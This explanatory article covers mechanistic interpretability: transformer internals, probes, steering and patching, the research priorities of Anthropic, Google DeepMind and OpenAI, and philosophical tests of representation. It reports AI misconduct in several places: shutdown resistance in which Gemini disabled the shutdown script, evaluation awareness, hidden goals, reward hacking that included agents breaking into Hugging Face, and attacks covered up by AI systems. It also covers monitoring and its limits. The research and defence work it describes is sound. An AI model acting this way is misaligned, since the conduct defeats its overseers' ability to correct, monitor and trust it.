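# Mechanistic interpretability at frontier AI developers and what it can show about a model's representations and beliefs

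## What do interpretability researchers look at inside a language model?

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of artificial intelligence research that studies the internal activity of neural networks to find out what they represent and how they compute their outputs. Today it mainly studies large language models, the networks behind assistants such as Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT. Developers design the training procedure, but they do not write the strategies the model learns. Training encodes these strategies in billions of unlabeled numbers called weights, so a researcher can look up every weight and still not know why the model gave a particular answer.

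Ordinary testing compares a model's inputs with its outputs. Interpretability researchers also record the numbers the model computes in between, and change some of them to see what happens. Anthropic's interpretability team has included Chris Olah, Joshua Batson and Jack Lindsey. Google DeepMind's has included Neel Nanda and Arthur Conmy. At OpenAI, Leo Gao and colleagues have done similar work on GPT-4's internal activity.

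### One prompt, layer by layer

A language model given the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. If each word here is one token, the prompt has eight. For each token, the model looks up a vector, an ordered list of numbers. The list has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones, according to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). That paper sets out the picture most of the field now uses of the transformer, the standard design for language models.

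The eight vectors then pass through a stack of layers. GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, has 96. Each layer computes something from the vectors and adds the result back to them:

vector after a layer = vector before it + attention output + MLP output

The vector at each position is therefore a running total, which researchers call the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues describe it as a communication channel. It does no processing itself, and whatever one layer adds stays available to later layers unless one of them cancels it. An activation is the list of numbers at one layer and one position. With eight tokens and 96 layers, there are 768 activations in the residual stream alone.

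The attention part of a layer moves information between positions. This is necessary because the vector at "is" starts with no information about Dallas. A transformer with no layers could only learn which token tends to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Each layer has many attention heads working in parallel. A head computes a "query" from the current position and a "key" from each position it can draw on. The better a key matches the query, the more the head copies from that position into the current one. One head at "is" might bring in information from "Dallas" and another from "capital".

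The other part, the multi-layer perceptron or MLP, works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix to get a longer list, typically four times as long, and applies a simple non-linear function to each entry. The classic choice, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others unchanged. A second matrix brings the list back to its original length. The entries of the longer list are the MLP's neurons. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, attributes much of the retrieval of facts to the MLPs. In this example, those facts would include the state that Dallas is in.

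After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into a score for each token in the vocabulary, and a standard function converts the scores into probabilities. If the model has computed the right answer, "Austin" has the highest probability. The software then picks a token, appends it to the prompt and runs the model again.

### Neurons and directions

A single neuron is the obvious thing to inspect. In image-recognition networks, researchers have found some neurons that respond to curves and little else. Such neurons seem to be rare in language models, as *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) reported. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several concepts that look unrelated to a human reader.

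Some of this may be only a matter of coordinates. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two neurons. When each neuron stores one concept, both concepts are easy to read. Rotating the concepts by 45 degrees makes each neuron respond to both, but the concepts stay at right angles to each other and no information is lost. They can still be read separately along the rotated directions, though not from individual neurons. In the residual stream, there is no reason to expect concepts to line up with individual entries, because one could rotate the whole stream, adjust the matrices around it to match, and get exactly the same behaviour. Concepts are more likely to line up with MLP neurons, because the non-linear function acts on each neuron separately.

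Individual neurons may be better units to study than most researchers had assumed. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for small sets of MLP neurons that control whether Meta's Llama 3.1 8B continues "The parents" with "are" or "is". About 200 neurons gave nearly full control, as small a set as they could build from learned components. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports that some learned components merely track a single neuron. However, learned components score better when researchers test how well a short description fits them.

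Most current work nonetheless starts from directions. An activation can be treated as an arrow in a space with one axis for each of its numbers. The linear representation hypothesis holds that a concept corresponds to a direction in that space, and that how far an activation points along the direction measures how strongly the concept is present. The idea draws heavily on a 2013 finding that subtracting the word vector for "man" from the one for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives a vector close to "queen". The pattern is less consistent than this famous example suggests. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that one well-known set of word vectors got 75% of such analogies right on one test and under 30% on a larger one.

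The strong form of the hypothesis says that every concept a model uses is a direction. This looks wrong, since some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, for example. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the strong form "almost certainly false" for transformers. The weak form says only that some concepts are directions. There is plenty of evidence for it, but Lee and colleagues object that almost no result could count against it. They want researchers to state the model, the layer, the definition of the concept and the dataset each time. An experiment on a small model trained on the board game Othello shows why the definition matters. Researchers tried to read off whether each disc was black or white, and got 62% to 75% right. When they used the same kind of network but asked whether each disc belonged to the player about to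 move or to the opponent, they got 99% right.

### A worked example in two dimensions

Two numbers are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the activation at "Dallas" in some middle layer is (3, 1), and suppose the model stores the concept "Texas" along (0.6, 0.8), a direction of length one. To read the concept, take the dot product, which means multiplying the matching entries and adding up:

3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6

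An activation at right angles to the direction would give zero, and one pointing the opposite way a negative number.

A researcher can steer the model towards Texas by adding a multiple of the "Texas" direction to the activation. Adding twice the direction, (1.2, 1.6), gives a new activation of (4.2, 2.6) and raises the reading along "Texas" from 2.6 to 4.6. The researcher then puts the new activation back in place, runs the remaining layers, and checks whether the output has changed.

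Now suppose the model also stores "cattle" along (1, 0). The two directions overlap, since their dot product is 0.6 rather than zero. The original activation (3, 1) is 1.25 times the Texas direction plus 2.25 times the cattle direction. So Texas contributed only 1.25 of the 2.6 reading, and cattle contributed the other 1.35 (2.25 × 0.6). Researchers call this unwanted contribution interference.

With only two concepts, taking the dot product with (0, 1.25) instead solves this problem. That vector is at right angles to "cattle", so the reading is 1.25, which is correct. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) make the general point in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* that the best vector for reading a concept can differ from the vector along which the model stores it. But if a third concept is added to the same two dimensions, no choice of dot products can separate all three in every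 combination.

### Superposition

Language involves far more concepts than there are numbers in an activation. According to the superposition hypothesis, models store the extra concepts as overlapping directions, which causes some interference. The interference can be small because, although a space of n dimensions has room for only n directions that are all at right angles, the number that can be *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with n.

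Most concepts are absent from most texts, and this also affects how many a model can represent. Elhage and colleagues trained tiny networks to compress five artificial features of unequal importance into two dimensions and then recover them. When all the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the others. When each was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

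A smaller example from Shi and colleagues shows the mechanism. Three concepts are represented by unit-length arrows in a plane, 120 degrees apart. If only one concept is present, at strength 1, the activation's dot product is 1 with that concept's arrow and −0.5 with each of the others. A ReLU sets the negative values to zero, so the recovery is exact. If all three concepts are present at equal strength, the arrows cancel to (0, 0). This is also the activation when no concept is present, so later computation can't distinguish the two cases.

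Garg and colleagues worked out how many dimensions are enough for a model to store m concepts and read them all by dot product, when at most k are present at once. That number grows roughly with k² times the logarithm of m. Adding many more concepts therefore takes few extra dimensions, while doubling how many one passage expresses at the same time roughly quadruples the number of dimensions.

Superposition is less well established in large models than in toy models. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, found strong superposition in four families of open models, which must represent more than fifty thousand tokens in at most a few thousand dimensions. But abstract concepts are harder to count than tokens. Barez and colleagues still consider superposition in large language models a hypothesis, partly because polysemantic neurons can also appear in networks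 that have more neurons than they need.

### Reading, decomposing and intervening

In a real model, the researcher can use a linear probe to estimate the Texas direction from examples. The researcher collects activations from many passages, labels each passage as being about Texas or not, and fits a weight to every entry so that the weighted sum separates the two groups. If the probe then sorts new passages correctly, the information can be decoded from the activations, but the model may not use it. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) stress in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that probes detect correlations. If passages about Texas also tend to be about cattle, for example, the probe may be detecting cattle. A probe that fails does not prove that the information is absent, as the Othello case shows.

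A probe also tests only for concepts that researchers chose in advance. To find other concepts, researchers decompose activations into features, which are concept-like components, usually directions, that are active only some of the time. The best-known tool for this is the sparse autoencoder, a network that learns a large dictionary of features and rebuilds each activation from a few of them.

Researchers have to intervene to find out whether the model uses what a probe or a feature picks out. Steering adds a direction, as above. Ablation removes a component to see what the model can no longer do. Patching replaces part of an activation with its value on another input. For the Dallas prompt, a natural choice is the same sentence with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". Suppose the activation at that position is then (−1, 1), which gives a Texas reading of 0.2. The table shows each intervention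 applied to the original activation, along the Texas direction only.

| Operation | Arithmetic | New activation | Texas reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | (3, 1) | 2.6 |
| Steering | add 2 × (0.6, 0.8) | (4.2, 2.6) | 4.6 |
| Ablation | subtract 2.6 × (0.6, 0.8) | (1.44, −1.08) | 0 |
| Patching | subtract 2.4 × (0.6, 0.8) | (1.56, −0.92) | 0.2 |

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes an experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated features for Texas before answering "Austin". When the researchers replaced those features with ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This showed that the Texas features affected the answer, which a probe could not have established. Random damage might have produced any wrong answer, but "Sacramento" is the one we would expect if the model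 first identifies the state and then retrieves its capital.

Interventions have their own pitfalls. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) warns that a steering direction estimated from limited data can also pick up concepts that happen to occur alongside the intended one. To ablate a neuron, researchers must choose a value to replace its activation. Setting it to zero is simple but may create an activation unlike any the model normally produces, so Arora and colleagues mostly use the neuron's average value over a dataset.

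### Training stages, written reasoning and model organisms

During pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, and can then continue almost any document in the voice of almost any author. During post-training, developers turn the model into an assistant by training it on examples of good replies and on rewards, which often come from a reward model, a separate network that scores replies. An interpretability finding can reflect either stage. For example, a direction for "lying" might come from pretraining on novels and court reports that describe liars, and be no evidence of whether the assistant lies.

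Many assistants also write out their reasoning before they answer. The model produces this text token by token, and each token goes back in as input, so the reasoning can influence the answer. But it is not a record of the model's activations. When users asked Claude how it had added 36 and 59, it described the standard method of carrying the one. Anthropic's researchers instead found two parallel paths in the model, one roughly estimating the sum and the other determining its last digit. In another case, Claude wrote as though it had calculated the cosine of a large number, but the researchers found no evidence of a calculation. These findings call for caution because Anthropic says its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts.

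Researchers test interpretability tools on model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known trait. With an ordinary model, researchers seldom know what there is to find, so they cannot easily tell whether a tool has found it. Anthropic describes a variant of Claude trained to pursue a hidden goal, which was to give responses that reward models are biased toward rating highly. The variant tended not to disclose this goal when asked directly, but researchers who examined its activations found features for it. Anthropic could check this finding because it had trained the goal into the model.

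## What do the leading developers want the research to establish?

For most of its history, Anthropic's interpretability team had a much broader aim than finding one planted goal. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, describes that aim as "fully understanding the mechanisms of neural network models". The team wanted to break a model into parts that a person could understand, then describe how those parts interact to produce behaviour. On its website, *Transformer Circuits Thread*, the team explains why: understanding the models should help people plan for safe AI.

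Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since narrowed their aims to explaining why a model did one particular thing, or finding an internal signal that monitoring software can act on. Either result requires much less knowledge than a full account of the model, but it can't support the same conclusions.

### The hope of complete understanding

Researchers call the original programme reverse engineering, by analogy with recovering a program's source code from the version a computer runs. It was still central in early 2025, when Sharkey and colleagues, including researchers from Anthropic and Google DeepMind, surveyed the field's open problems.

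An activation is a list of numbers, and the number of possible activations grows exponentially with the length of the list, so nobody could check a model one activation at a time. If every activation is a sum of features, and each feature means the same thing wherever it appears, researchers can study the features separately and then work out how they combine. For a complete account, they would also have to explain whatever the features leave out, because what they are looking for might be there.

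Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set a goal in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* that interpretability should reliably detect most problems in a model by 2027. In the longer run, he hoped for something like a brain scan that would have a high chance of revealing whether a model tends to deceive people or seek power. He saw the field as racing against the growing capability of models.

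Even a good scan falls short of a guarantee, and how far short depends on how often it misses. Suppose researchers put the chance that a new model has a dangerous goal at 10%. Suppose also that their tool finds such goals half the time and never raises a false alarm. If the tool finds nothing, the chance is still about 5%:

(0.10 × 0.5) / (0.10 × 0.5 + 0.90) ≈ 0.05

With a tool that finds 95% of dangerous goals, the same clean result would lower the chance to about 0.6%. Researchers can measure the detection rate on model organisms, but only for the kinds of goal they thought to plant. They don't know the rate for a goal that a capable model has learned to hide in a new way.

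Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, accepts this asymmetry. Henry (2026), in *Whatever the Odds*, quotes him as optimistic about using interpretability to demonstrate that a model is misaligned, meaning it pursues aims its developers did not intend. But Nanda thinks that "failure to do so tells us little". Henry adds that today's tools rely on regularities, such as models representing concepts as directions, which may not hold in a far more capable model.

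### Google DeepMind's pragmatic turn

During 2025, Nanda's team stopped treating complete reverse engineering as its goal. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) wrote that they changed course partly because progress towards that goal, including their own, had disappointed them. Most existing techniques also struggled with the behaviour that now matters most, in which large models act as agents in complicated environments and reason at length. And models had become capable enough to show worrying behaviour, so researchers could directly study more of what they had previously only speculated about.

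The team also thought the ambitious programme had stalled because networks seem to contain both some legible structure, which accounts for the main features of their behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules of thumb that matter for performance too. Interpretability's successes had come from the legible structure. After spending much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, the team decided that the method did not justify the effort the field was putting into it.

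One success at Anthropic particularly impressed Nanda. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour, the rate fell to 0%, apparently because the model had become much better at recognizing tests. Lindsey's team computed the difference between the model's activations on prompts about being tested and on prompts about talking to a real user, then subtracted it while the model ran. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. Nanda (2025), in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, pointed out that the team needed only this subtraction, not a near-complete understanding of the model.

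Under the team's new procedure, researchers first consider what would help bring about a good outcome from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work. They then choose an intermediate goal, which Nanda and colleagues call a North Star, such as making future models stop believing they are being tested. Since those models don't exist yet, the researchers also choose a proxy task, an objective test on a current model that should track progress towards the goal. They try the simplest methods first, such as prompting, reading the model's written reasoning, probing and steering, and develop something more complicated only if these fail. Researchers may still follow their curiosity, but the team aims to check after about two weeks whether they have found anything that helps on a real task.

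The team's investigation of shutdown resistance shows how much its work can differ from mechanistic interpretability as most people understand it. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving a series of maths problems in a computer terminal when a message warned it that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown before it had finished. The shutdown script was also in the terminal, and the model sometimes disabled it. It occasionally resisted even after being explicitly asked to allow the shutdown.

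After reading Gemini's written reasoning, the researchers hypothesised that the model was confused by two instructions it could not both follow, which is a simpler explanation than the self-preservation its behaviour suggests. When they added a sentence saying that shutdown took absolute precedence over the maths, Gemini always complied. They never examined its activations. Nanda and colleagues accept that work like this is broader than mechanistic interpretability, and they don't think the label matters.

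To explain a behaviour this way, researchers need to identify a likely cause, change it and see whether the behaviour changes. The result may not carry over to other models. In follow-up work by the research group Palisade, some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer instruction. Nanda's team suspects that models specialized for coding treat the script as a puzzle to solve, but it couldn't check this because it had no access to the models' internals.

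### Anthropic's priorities in December 2026

Anthropic announced its own change a year later, on 3 December 2026. Lindsey writes that the team now favours work likely to affect AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team also studies what he calls model cognition at several levels of abstraction, rather than always working up from the smallest components.

Lindsey gives the needs of present-day safety work, including monitoring, as a main reason for this research. Developers mostly monitor their models with black-box methods, reading outputs and written reasoning. He fears that these methods will miss more as models do more of their thinking without writing it down. He cites Anthropic's finding that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems when its written reasoning contains nothing relevant, and OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's written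 reasoning is less useful for monitoring than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol's. White-box monitoring, which inspects a model's activations directly, might catch what the text leaves out.

Developers also need interpretability to investigate incidents. AI systems, including Claude, have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. After such an incident, the developer has to find the cause and explain it publicly. Lindsey says these investigations often depend on what the model was "thinking" when it acted, or on what in its context drove the decision. His team also wants to predict how a given kind of training will affect a model's alignment, since developers would rather prevent bad behaviour than trace it afterwards.

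According to Sina's *深度解读｜Anthropic可解释性研究转向* (2026), a Chinese commentary on the update, Anthropic does not consider white-box monitoring reliable enough to be a main safeguard. For now, it is a second check that can catch some problems black-box methods miss. To find the cause of a behaviour, the researchers change the context, run the model repeatedly from the same point, analyse its activations and look for the components involved. AI research agents have made some early progress in locating components linked to alignment problems.

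Anthropic's team still does basic science, studying how models think and how they generalize from their training, including which internal states they can report and how they represent emotions and personas. Lindsey's approach also differs a little from the one Nanda recommends. When Nanda and colleagues compared the two approaches in 2025, Lindsey said he found objective tasks useful for validating a result at the end but less helpful as a guide during the research, and he was wary of focusing on them too much. He preferred to start from an interesting question, such as what the assistant's persona consists of, and try many methods until the answer became clear.

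### OpenAI and Goodfire

OpenAI's public statements have stayed closer to the original ambition. In 2023 the company proposed using AI systems to search models' internals for signs of problems, as one way to check that the models were aligned. In November 2025, when it presented a method for training models with simpler internal connections, it described mechanistic interpretability as an attempt to reverse engineer a model's computations completely. It acknowledged that this approach had been less immediately useful than reading a model's written reasoning, but said that a complete explanation would rest on fewer assumptions.

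In late 2026, OpenAI held talks with Goodfire, an interpretability start-up, about a possible acquisition or partnership. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was especially interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher now at Goodfire. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers can now understand most neurons even in very large models, and that the outlook for mechanistic understanding may be far better than he had feared.

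Altman's interest in Cammarata suggests that he had not given up on the larger ambition, but we can't tell from it what OpenAI would have wanted from a deal. Goodfire also does work that a developer could use now. Its paper *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), by Leon Bergen, Usha Bhalla and colleagues, describes probes that detect reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend. OpenAI had an obvious use for such probes, because in July 2026 hundreds of its agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face while trying to find out how to cheat on an evaluation.

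Monitoring a model requires less understanding than explaining it, but a monitor has to be very accurate. Suppose a developer runs a million agent sessions, 100 of which involve reward hacking. A probe that catches 90% of the hacks and wrongly flags 1% of the honest sessions would flag about 10,090 sessions, only 90 of them real hacks. The probe may still be useful if a second, more expensive check can examine the flagged sessions. The developer can measure both error rates without knowing how the model computes the signal the probe detects, if the test cases resemble the ones that matter.

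### Did the field give up too early?

Nanda argues against the original aim partly from experience. In *Interview: Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, he says that fully understanding a model "hasn't really panned out". He sees no realistic way to get past the complexity and provide the robust guarantees that some people want. Wiblin, who interviewed him for the 80,000 Hours podcast, says Nanda thinks the most ambitious vision is "probably dead". Nanda does not conclude that the field has failed, because partial understanding has already been useful and he expects no other line of research to provide highly reliable safeguards against superintelligence either.

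A critic commenting on the team's post objected to its whole style of reasoning. He argued that important scientific ideas mostly come from open-ended curiosity and that their uses are nearly impossible to predict. He asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin having to work out how their theories would change the world before inventing them, and considering only plans that would produce results within ten years. He worried that a generation of safety researchers had settled for small improvements and forgotten that they could aim for a real theory of intelligence.

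Others answered that most progress comes from small improvements, and that people who choose to work on them may believe they can substantially reduce the risk that way. One commenter said that open-ended curiosity had also driven much of the AI progress that now worries safety researchers. Another had been sceptical of mechanistic interpretability for years and thought the disappointment had been foreseeable.

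Nanda and colleagues had conceded part of the critics' case in advance. They say undirected research might produce the biggest discoveries, and that their own team disagrees about how much of it to do. They can't rule out that reverse engineering would succeed with more time. They argue that the next researcher to enter the field should be nudged away from curiosity-driven work because, in their experience, that person will probably be drawn to it anyway. They also deny that pressure to be useful to Google caused the change.

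*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026) raises a different objection, about how projects are scored. It argues that interpretability methods take more resources than the black-box methods pragmatic researchers compare them with. The projects that survive will then be those that beat the black-box methods, whether or not they taught anyone how the model works. On this view, researchers should commit either to understanding the model or to improving the metric, because improving the metric will take priority whenever they attempt both.

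Advocates of the pragmatic approach reply that a proxy task can itself test understanding. Researchers who think they know why a model does something can predict what will happen when they change the supposed cause. They can also try to find a hidden goal that colleagues have planted. This answers the objection in principle, but researchers don't always agree about what a given task measures. Google DeepMind's team counted the poor performance of sparse autoencoders on probing tasks as evidence against the hope that the autoencoders would give a complete and crisp decomposition. Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, disputed that the experiments tested this at all.

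Neither side has strong evidence about what another decade of ambitious work would produce. The Sonnet 4.5 result shows that a simple method can solve an urgent problem, which is a good reason to try others, but it doesn't show that deeper understanding is impossible. A few years of disappointing results are some evidence against ambitious work, but they came from a small field using a handful of techniques. Some people are still working on the theory. CarolusRenniusVitellius (2026) argues in *Slouching Towards Interpretability* that researchers don't yet have a clear account of what a "circuit" in a network is, and that they should treat this as the central problem instead of a detail to settle later.

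### Does a useful tool need claims about belief?

The pragmatic approach is attractive partly because it seems to avoid hard questions about minds. If subtracting a vector makes a safety test more informative, it may not matter whether the model believed anything. But the developers still describe models as believing things. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe a tool that turns activations into text, which Anthropic used to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release. They report cases in which Claude "believed, but did not say" that it was being evaluated.

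Anthropic and Goodfire could mostly do without words like "know" when monitoring models. The title of Goodfire's paper says that models "know" when they are reward hacking, but its probes need only a signal that reliably accompanies the behaviour. The word matters more when a model invents a new way to cheat. If the signal reflects the model's recognition that it is cheating, it should appear in the new case too. If it reflects something more superficial, such as the presence of files containing test answers, the probe will probably fail on a cheat that involves no such files.

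An experiment at Anthropic shows that researchers can sometimes measure a model's behaviour without learning what it believes. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025, *Circuits Updates*) gave 129 two-choice questions to Claude 3.5 Haiku, which answered all of them correctly. When they added a statement that the user intended to do harm with the answer, it answered only 48.1% correctly. They asked whether the model now believed the wrong answers or was deliberately withholding the right ones.

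Accuracy alone can't show whether the model was hiding the answers or had lost track of them. A model that deliberately gave the wrong answer every time would score 0%, but one that withheld the answer on roughly half the questions would score about 50%, the same as one that had lost track of the answers and was guessing. The researchers found that features for harm and refusal combined to turn attention heads away from the correct option. Steering against a single refusal feature restored most of the lost accuracy, bringing it to 93%. This is good evidence about the mechanism, but a developer who wanted to know whether the model is inclined to mislead users would need more, because the same intervention could work whether a model was distracted from the answer or hiding it.

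The Sonnet 4.5 case falls in between. To discount the 0% score, Anthropic had to show that something inside the model tracked whether it was being tested, and that this made the model behave better. Subtracting the vector gave evidence of the effect on behaviour, but Nanda and colleagues note that the vector might also have contained concepts related to misalignment, in which case subtracting it could have produced the bad behaviour directly. They doubt this, but think researchers should check. Anthropic could do all of this without settling whether the state counted as a belief.

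Claims about belief are hardest to avoid when a developer investigates an incident. Nanda imagines a model that puts a serious security flaw into the code its developer uses to monitor AI systems. The model may have been confused about what the code was for, or it may have understood and wanted to escape monitoring. The flaw would be the same in both cases, and the same component might have produced it. But confusion would call for clearer instructions, as it did with Gemini, while sabotage might be a reason to withdraw the model. To choose a response, the developer has to find out what the model believed the code was for.

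## When does a pattern of activity represent something?

To learn what a model believed a piece of code was for, a developer first has to find an internal state that represents the code's purpose. Machine learning researchers often call any activation between input and output a representation, and in that sense the developer wouldn't need to search for one. Philosophers of cognitive science use the word more narrowly, for states that help explain behaviour by standing for something. An explanation such as "the model broke the monitor because it took the file for test code" relies on the narrower sense.

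### Three conditions

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turns three conditions from the philosophical literature into experiments. A pattern of activations represents a property if it carries information about the property, if the model uses that information to do its task, and if it can misrepresent the property.

A pattern of activity can carry information about something without representing it. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, points out that a map of Toronto carries information about the city's streets, but also about the ink available at the factory that printed it. Someone navigating by the map uses only the information about streets, so the map doesn't represent the ink.

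The condition about error is less obvious. Smoke carries information about fire, but smoke from a stage machine isn't in error, whereas a smoke alarm set off by bathroom steam is, because its job is to indicate fire. Nobody assigned jobs to a model's activations, so their standard of correctness has to come from somewhere else. Nicholas Shea's "varitel semantics", Harding's main philosophical example, suggests that it can come from what the system was selected or trained to do. On Shea's account, a component represents a property when it carries correlational information about that property that helps explain how the system performs a "task function", a robust behaviour stabilized by a process such as selection or learning. Training is a process of this kind. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) reports an argument by Mollo and Millière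 that training therefore gives a model's internal states functions, which those states can fail to fulfil.

Yetman would drop Harding's condition that error be possible. If a map shows Toronto's highways correctly and everything else wrongly, a driver who stays on the highways does as well with it as with a perfect map, so accuracy alone doesn't explain success. That seems right, but the map still meets Harding's condition, because it is wrong about the side streets whether or not anyone drives there. The condition is worth keeping because developers often want to explain a model's failures. A belief would have to meet further conditions, such as cohering with the model's other states.

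### A worked example

Suppose a model has to choose between "waves" and "wave" after "The man" or "The man with the children". One of its activations consists of two numbers, (a, b). Each is normally 1 when the subject is singular and −1 when it is plural. The later layers compute

score for "waves" − score for "wave" = 2a + 0b

If these are the only two options, a difference of 2 gives "waves" a probability of about 88%, and a difference of 0 gives it 50%. Suppose also that b is always right, while a is sometimes wrong when another noun comes between the subject and the verb.

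| Sentence | Intervention | (a, b) | Score difference | Probability of "waves" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The man … | none | (1, 1) | 2 | 88% |
| The man … | set b to 0 | (1, 0) | 2 | 88% |
| The man … | set a to 0 | (0, 1) | 0 | 50% |
| The man with the children … | none | (−1, 1) | −2 | 12% |
| The man with the children … | set a to 1 | (1, 1) | 2 | 88% |

A probe identifies whether the subject is singular or plural perfectly from b, and less accurately from a. But ablating b changes nothing, because the later layers multiply it by zero. It is a that represents whether the subject is singular, even though the probe does better on b.

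In the longer sentence, *a* misrepresents the subject. It has the value that normally goes with a plural subject, and the model gives the answer that would be right for a plural. Correcting *a* also corrects the model's answer. A researcher who had only the probe on *b* would conclude that the model "knew" the subject was singular and answered wrongly anyway. If the question had been about something more serious than grammar, the wrong answer could look like deception.

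Researchers produced an error of this kind deliberately when they replaced Claude's Texas features with California ones and it answered "Sacramento". Harding describes how to test for an error that arises naturally. Suppose BERT, a Google language model from 2018, classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that it treated "waltzes" as a verb. The researcher changes the activation so that probes classify the word as a noun, while keeping their readings of other properties about the same. If the suspicion is right, BERT should now rate the sentence as more likely to be grammatical.

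### What a probe can establish

The standard measure of information is mutual information, the amount by which knowing the activation h reduces uncertainty about the property Z:

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If singular and plural subjects are equally common, H(Z) is one bit. Knowing b removes all of that uncertainty, so b carries one bit about number. A probe's average error on new examples puts an upper limit on the remaining uncertainty, so a successful probe shows that the activation carries at least a certain amount of information.

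However, a probe may learn the answers itself. Suppose it has to label words as nouns, verbs and so on. "Children" is always a noun, so a probe that recognizes the word and memorizes its label will score well even if the model has computed nothing about parts of speech. Hewitt and Liang introduced a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They gave each word in the vocabulary a random label, which it kept in every context, and trained the same kind of probe to predict those labels. The model had no reason to compute them, so success on this control task should come from the probe. The measure they proposed is

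selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A probe that scores 97% on the real labels and 60% on the random ones has a selectivity of 37 points. Barez and colleagues explain that when selectivity is low, researchers can't tell whether the probe found the property or relied on something else. On part-of-speech tagging, Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than small neural networks of similar accuracy.

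Control tasks can mislead too. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a new kind of probe that got 74.48% of the random labels right, only 19.80 points below its score on real parts of speech. By this measure it was the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that activations can't contain information about random labels. Activations usually identify the word, and the word determines its label.

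The best control depends on which shortcut a probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning would make a patch succeed. Patches from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. The study therefore also trained control probes on labels shuffled among activations at the same position. All 50 real probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 for a Llama model and 0.263 for a Qwen model, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfection 1. Position therefore can't be the whole explanation. However, no control task can show whether the model uses what the probe finds, and the probe on b would pass all of them.

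### What interventions add

Harding's test for whether a model uses a piece of information is an idealized ablation. The ablation should remove the information in every form that later layers could plausibly use, and leave information about other properties alone. The output should then get worse in the expected way. If a model gives "is" 99% and "are" 1%, removing the information about whether the subject is singular or plural should bring both towards 50%. If the ablated model instead gives "was" 99% and "were" 1%, its answer may have got worse, but the ablation has disturbed the information about tense and left the information about number intact.

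Real experiments only approximate this ideal, because nobody can train every possible probe or list every property that needs protecting. Ablations that change nothing are especially hard to interpret. In the worked example, we know the model ignores b because we can see the zero. In a large model, the information might also lie along another direction, or a normally inactive component might take over. *Refit the Probe* (2026) is subtitled "Single-Direction Ablation Is Not a Necessity Test". One precaution is to train a new probe after the ablation to see whether the information is still there.

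Patching allows a more specific prediction than ablation, such as that the model will answer "Sacramento" in the Texas experiment. Steering often uses values that the model would never produce on its own. When Anthropic's researchers held a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge at ten times its usual maximum, Claude 3 Sonnet said that it was the bridge. Beckmann and Queloz conclude that the model actively exploits the feature. The reply suggests that the feature concerns the bridge, but because the value was so high, it is weaker evidence of what the feature does when the model reads an ordinary travel guide.

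Any of these results may also hold for only one task. Harding accepts this and defines representation relative to a task. Yetman wants a representation to help explain behavior across tasks, as a map of Toronto should help explain how someone gets from any point in the city to any other. Researchers can test for this by repeating the intervention on several tasks for which the property matters.

### Causal abstraction

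Patching can also test a hypothesis about a whole computation. Causal abstraction is a framework for deciding whether a network implements a simpler algorithm. Intervening on a variable in the algorithm must have the same effect as the matching intervention on the network. A common test case is the prompt "Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which the model should complete with "Juana".

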